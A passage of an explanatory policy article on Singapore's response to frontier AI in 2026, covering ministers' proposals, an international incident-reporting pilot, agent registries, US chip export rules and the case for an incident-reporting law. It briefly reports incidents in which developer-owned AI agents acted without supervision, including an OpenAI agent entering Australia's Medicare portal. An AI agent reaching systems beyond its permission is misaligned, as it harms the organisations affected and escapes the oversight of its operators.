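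A framework convention is the treaty equivalent of a basic act, and the detailed duties can take years to follow. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but the first binding emissions targets under it took effect only in 2005. An AI treaty would also leave out nearly all frontier developers unless the United States and China joined.

### Stronger safeguards for high-risk uses

According to Chee's *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* (2026), Teo said on 2 October that frontier companies' safeguards were important but insufficient, because criminals can use models that anyone can download and run. She said Singapore therefore had "no better alternative" than to strengthen its cyber defences. The Cyber Security Agency advised organisations to fix known flaws, watch their networks for unusual behaviour and use AI to find weaknesses before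 attackers do.

This is a good argument for better defences, since a duty on OpenAI would not affect a hacker running a downloaded model. But it does not apply to the incidents at Hugging Face or in Australia, where the agents belonged to the developer.

On 6 October Teo said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI as systems became more autonomous, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). Her ministry told Parliament that Singapore must be clear about what AI may do and keep humans "in control and accountable where it matters". Of the autumn statements, Teo's came closest to proposing new domestic rules. The word "uses" suggests that the safeguards would apply mainly to organisations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals. Ministers did not say whether the safeguards would be law or guidance. On 7 October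 Tan said the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for AI agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

The government also said on 6 October that nobody had reported a cyberattack by an unsupervised AI agent on a Singapore government agency. This is only partly reassuring, because Australia's government could have said the same in August, two months after an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare portal.

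### Talks with frontier companies

On 13 October, K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said he had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and other companies around the time of a cybersecurity conference in Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). He mainly asked the companies to tell governments in real time exactly what has happened, and he also asked for early warning of incidents. At a closed-door meeting, other countries urged Anthropic and OpenAI to report faster, as Ng reports in *Singapore International Cyber Week* (2026).

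Real-time reporting would be faster than any deadline in the Californian or New York laws. But Shanmugam was asking for cooperation that companies had not promised, so one that took three months to tell Singapore about an incident would not be breaking a commitment. Speed also depends on how soon the developer notices the incident, which took OpenAI weeks in the Medicare case.

Shanmugam used the conference to launch a new national cybersecurity strategy. Under it, the government expects to introduce a service in 2027 that blocks connections to websites known to be malicious. The strategy gives no date for imposing duties on developers.

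On 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. Participating countries would agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then find a secure way to exchange it, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Wong said that knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, even though governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures. He added that near misses may not trigger existing reporting requirements.

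The pilot could therefore collect evidence that developers lack or prefer not to publish. It would be voluntary, and Finland and Norway set no timetable for the expert talks that would follow, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Wong took aviation as his model, but aviation reporting is partly mandatory. International rules require the country where a serious accident happens to notify the countries where the aircraft was registered and built.

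### How far Singapore has moved

| Date | Speaker | Proposal | Kind of measure | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September | Teo | Safety arrangements like aviation's, in time | Possible future regulation; no law proposed | Developers and users |
| 26 September | Balakrishnan | Explore a UN convention and a standards body | International rules | Developers |
| 6 October | Teo | Study stronger safeguards for high-risk uses | Undecided | Users |
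| 13 October | Shanmugam | Real-time information and early warning | Cooperation | Developers |
| 28 October | Wong | Incident-reporting pilot | Voluntary international cooperation | Developers and users |
| 4 November | Jasmin Lau | Standards for agents, perhaps a registry later | Industry standards | Users |

During a debate in Parliament, Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry where people could check an AI agent's identity and what it had permission to do. Lau, another senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, supported the aim but wanted to work with industry and emerging standards first, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). The central bank is developing a system with banks and AI companies to verify an agent's authority before it completes a transaction. The government's technology agency is building an internal register of the agents that public bodies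 use and the officers responsible for them.

These systems would help establish who is accountable when an agent empties a bank account, but they place no duties on frontier developers.

Singapore has therefore changed its diplomacy more than its law. Ministers now speak directly about frontier developers, whom most of the earlier guidance left out, and they support binding international oversight. At home, the government is still assessing, as it promised in May, whether Singapore needs a general AI law. In July MDDI said it would act in good time where existing measures were inadequate and "a suitable response can be designed". When a member of parliament later asked about tighter requirements for agents, the ministry referred to that answer. There is no timetable, but a law in 2027 remains possible, since Parliament passed the 2024 election law quickly.

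### The American chip rule

On 16 November the US government announced tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to five countries, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) reports that exporters need a licence to send the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Providing remote access to the chips also requires a licence, according to Low's *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance* (2026).

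The rule targets China. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best American chips may be able to rent them over the internet from a data centre in South-East Asia. In *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026), Garekar warns that the crackdown could end the region's data centre boom.

Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent do not need a licence if they meet certain reporting requirements, so Amazon and Microsoft could keep importing chips. A Singaporean data centre company would have to apply for a licence, which the US government could refuse. Singapore may lose less computing capacity than the rule first suggests, but American companies would own a larger share of what remains.

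The government also needs that capacity for its own plans. Low reports that the rule raised uncertainty over computing just as Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong was presenting three national AI projects in finance, which aim to fight financial crime, improve access to loans and make transactions by AI agents safe. Singapore's standing as a trusted place to do business is also at risk if Washington sees it as a route around export controls.

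Speaking in San Francisco, Teo responded by seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, according to Ng's *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions* (2026). She said Singapore was still investigating Megaspeed, a company building a large data centre in Malaysia, as Stan reports in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (2026). Wong offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use the chips, and promised firm action against any that used the country to evade controls, according to Tham's *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (2026). By 18 November, the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

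Singapore depends on American models as well as American chips. In July a member of parliament asked about a US order barring foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. MDDI (2026) replied that frontier models helped with advanced research and cybersecurity, but that other capable models were available for most purposes. The ministry expected export controls and geopolitics to keep affecting access, and planned to use several providers.

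### Does dependence explain the caution?

No minister has publicly said that Singapore avoids regulating American developers because it needs their technology. Shanmugam came closest when he said, "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies", and that countries "have to work with them", but he was explaining why governments should cooperate with the companies, not why they should avoid legislating. The ministry's July answer about access to models does not mention regulation of their developers.

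Dependence probably still encourages caution, because a government asking Washington for chip licences has a reason not to start another dispute with American companies. But the chip rule cannot explain the voluntary system, which is almost eight years older, or the statements of September and October. Light regulation did not protect Singapore from the rule, because Washington was concerned about Chinese access to chips, not how Singapore treats developers.

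### Wait for international rules, or legislate now?

One argument for waiting is that Singapore has limited power over foreign developers. A treaty could commit the governments that do, and give Singapore a say in the rules. Balakrishnan wanted every state to have a meaningful stake, not only those with the most advanced models. Waiting would also give technical standards time to develop. Earlier in 2026, MDDI said it would update its policies as standards and safeguards matured.

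These arguments are strong against separate Singaporean rules for training models, but much weaker against a duty to report incidents. Shanmugam can ask OpenAI for early warning, but his talks give Singapore no legal right to it, and a UN convention could be years away.

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face incident, but Californian officials said it did not meet their state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI. A reporting law in Singapore would therefore need a broader definition of a reportable incident than California's to cover the near misses Wong described. GovAI also points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation after a report. The public learned of recent incidents from companies' own disclosures, hacked businesses, researchers and government testers,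 even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

Singapore could pass a reporting law while it continues to negotiate a treaty. The law could require developers that offer models in the country to report incidents affecting Singapore, using the same categories as Wong's pilot. This would require little more than Shanmugam already wants, and OpenAI told Australia's parliamentary inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting. Singapore already issues orders to large American companies over scams. A reporting law could make developers more guarded in informal talks, especially about near misses, but without one Singapore has few ways to tell what they leave out.
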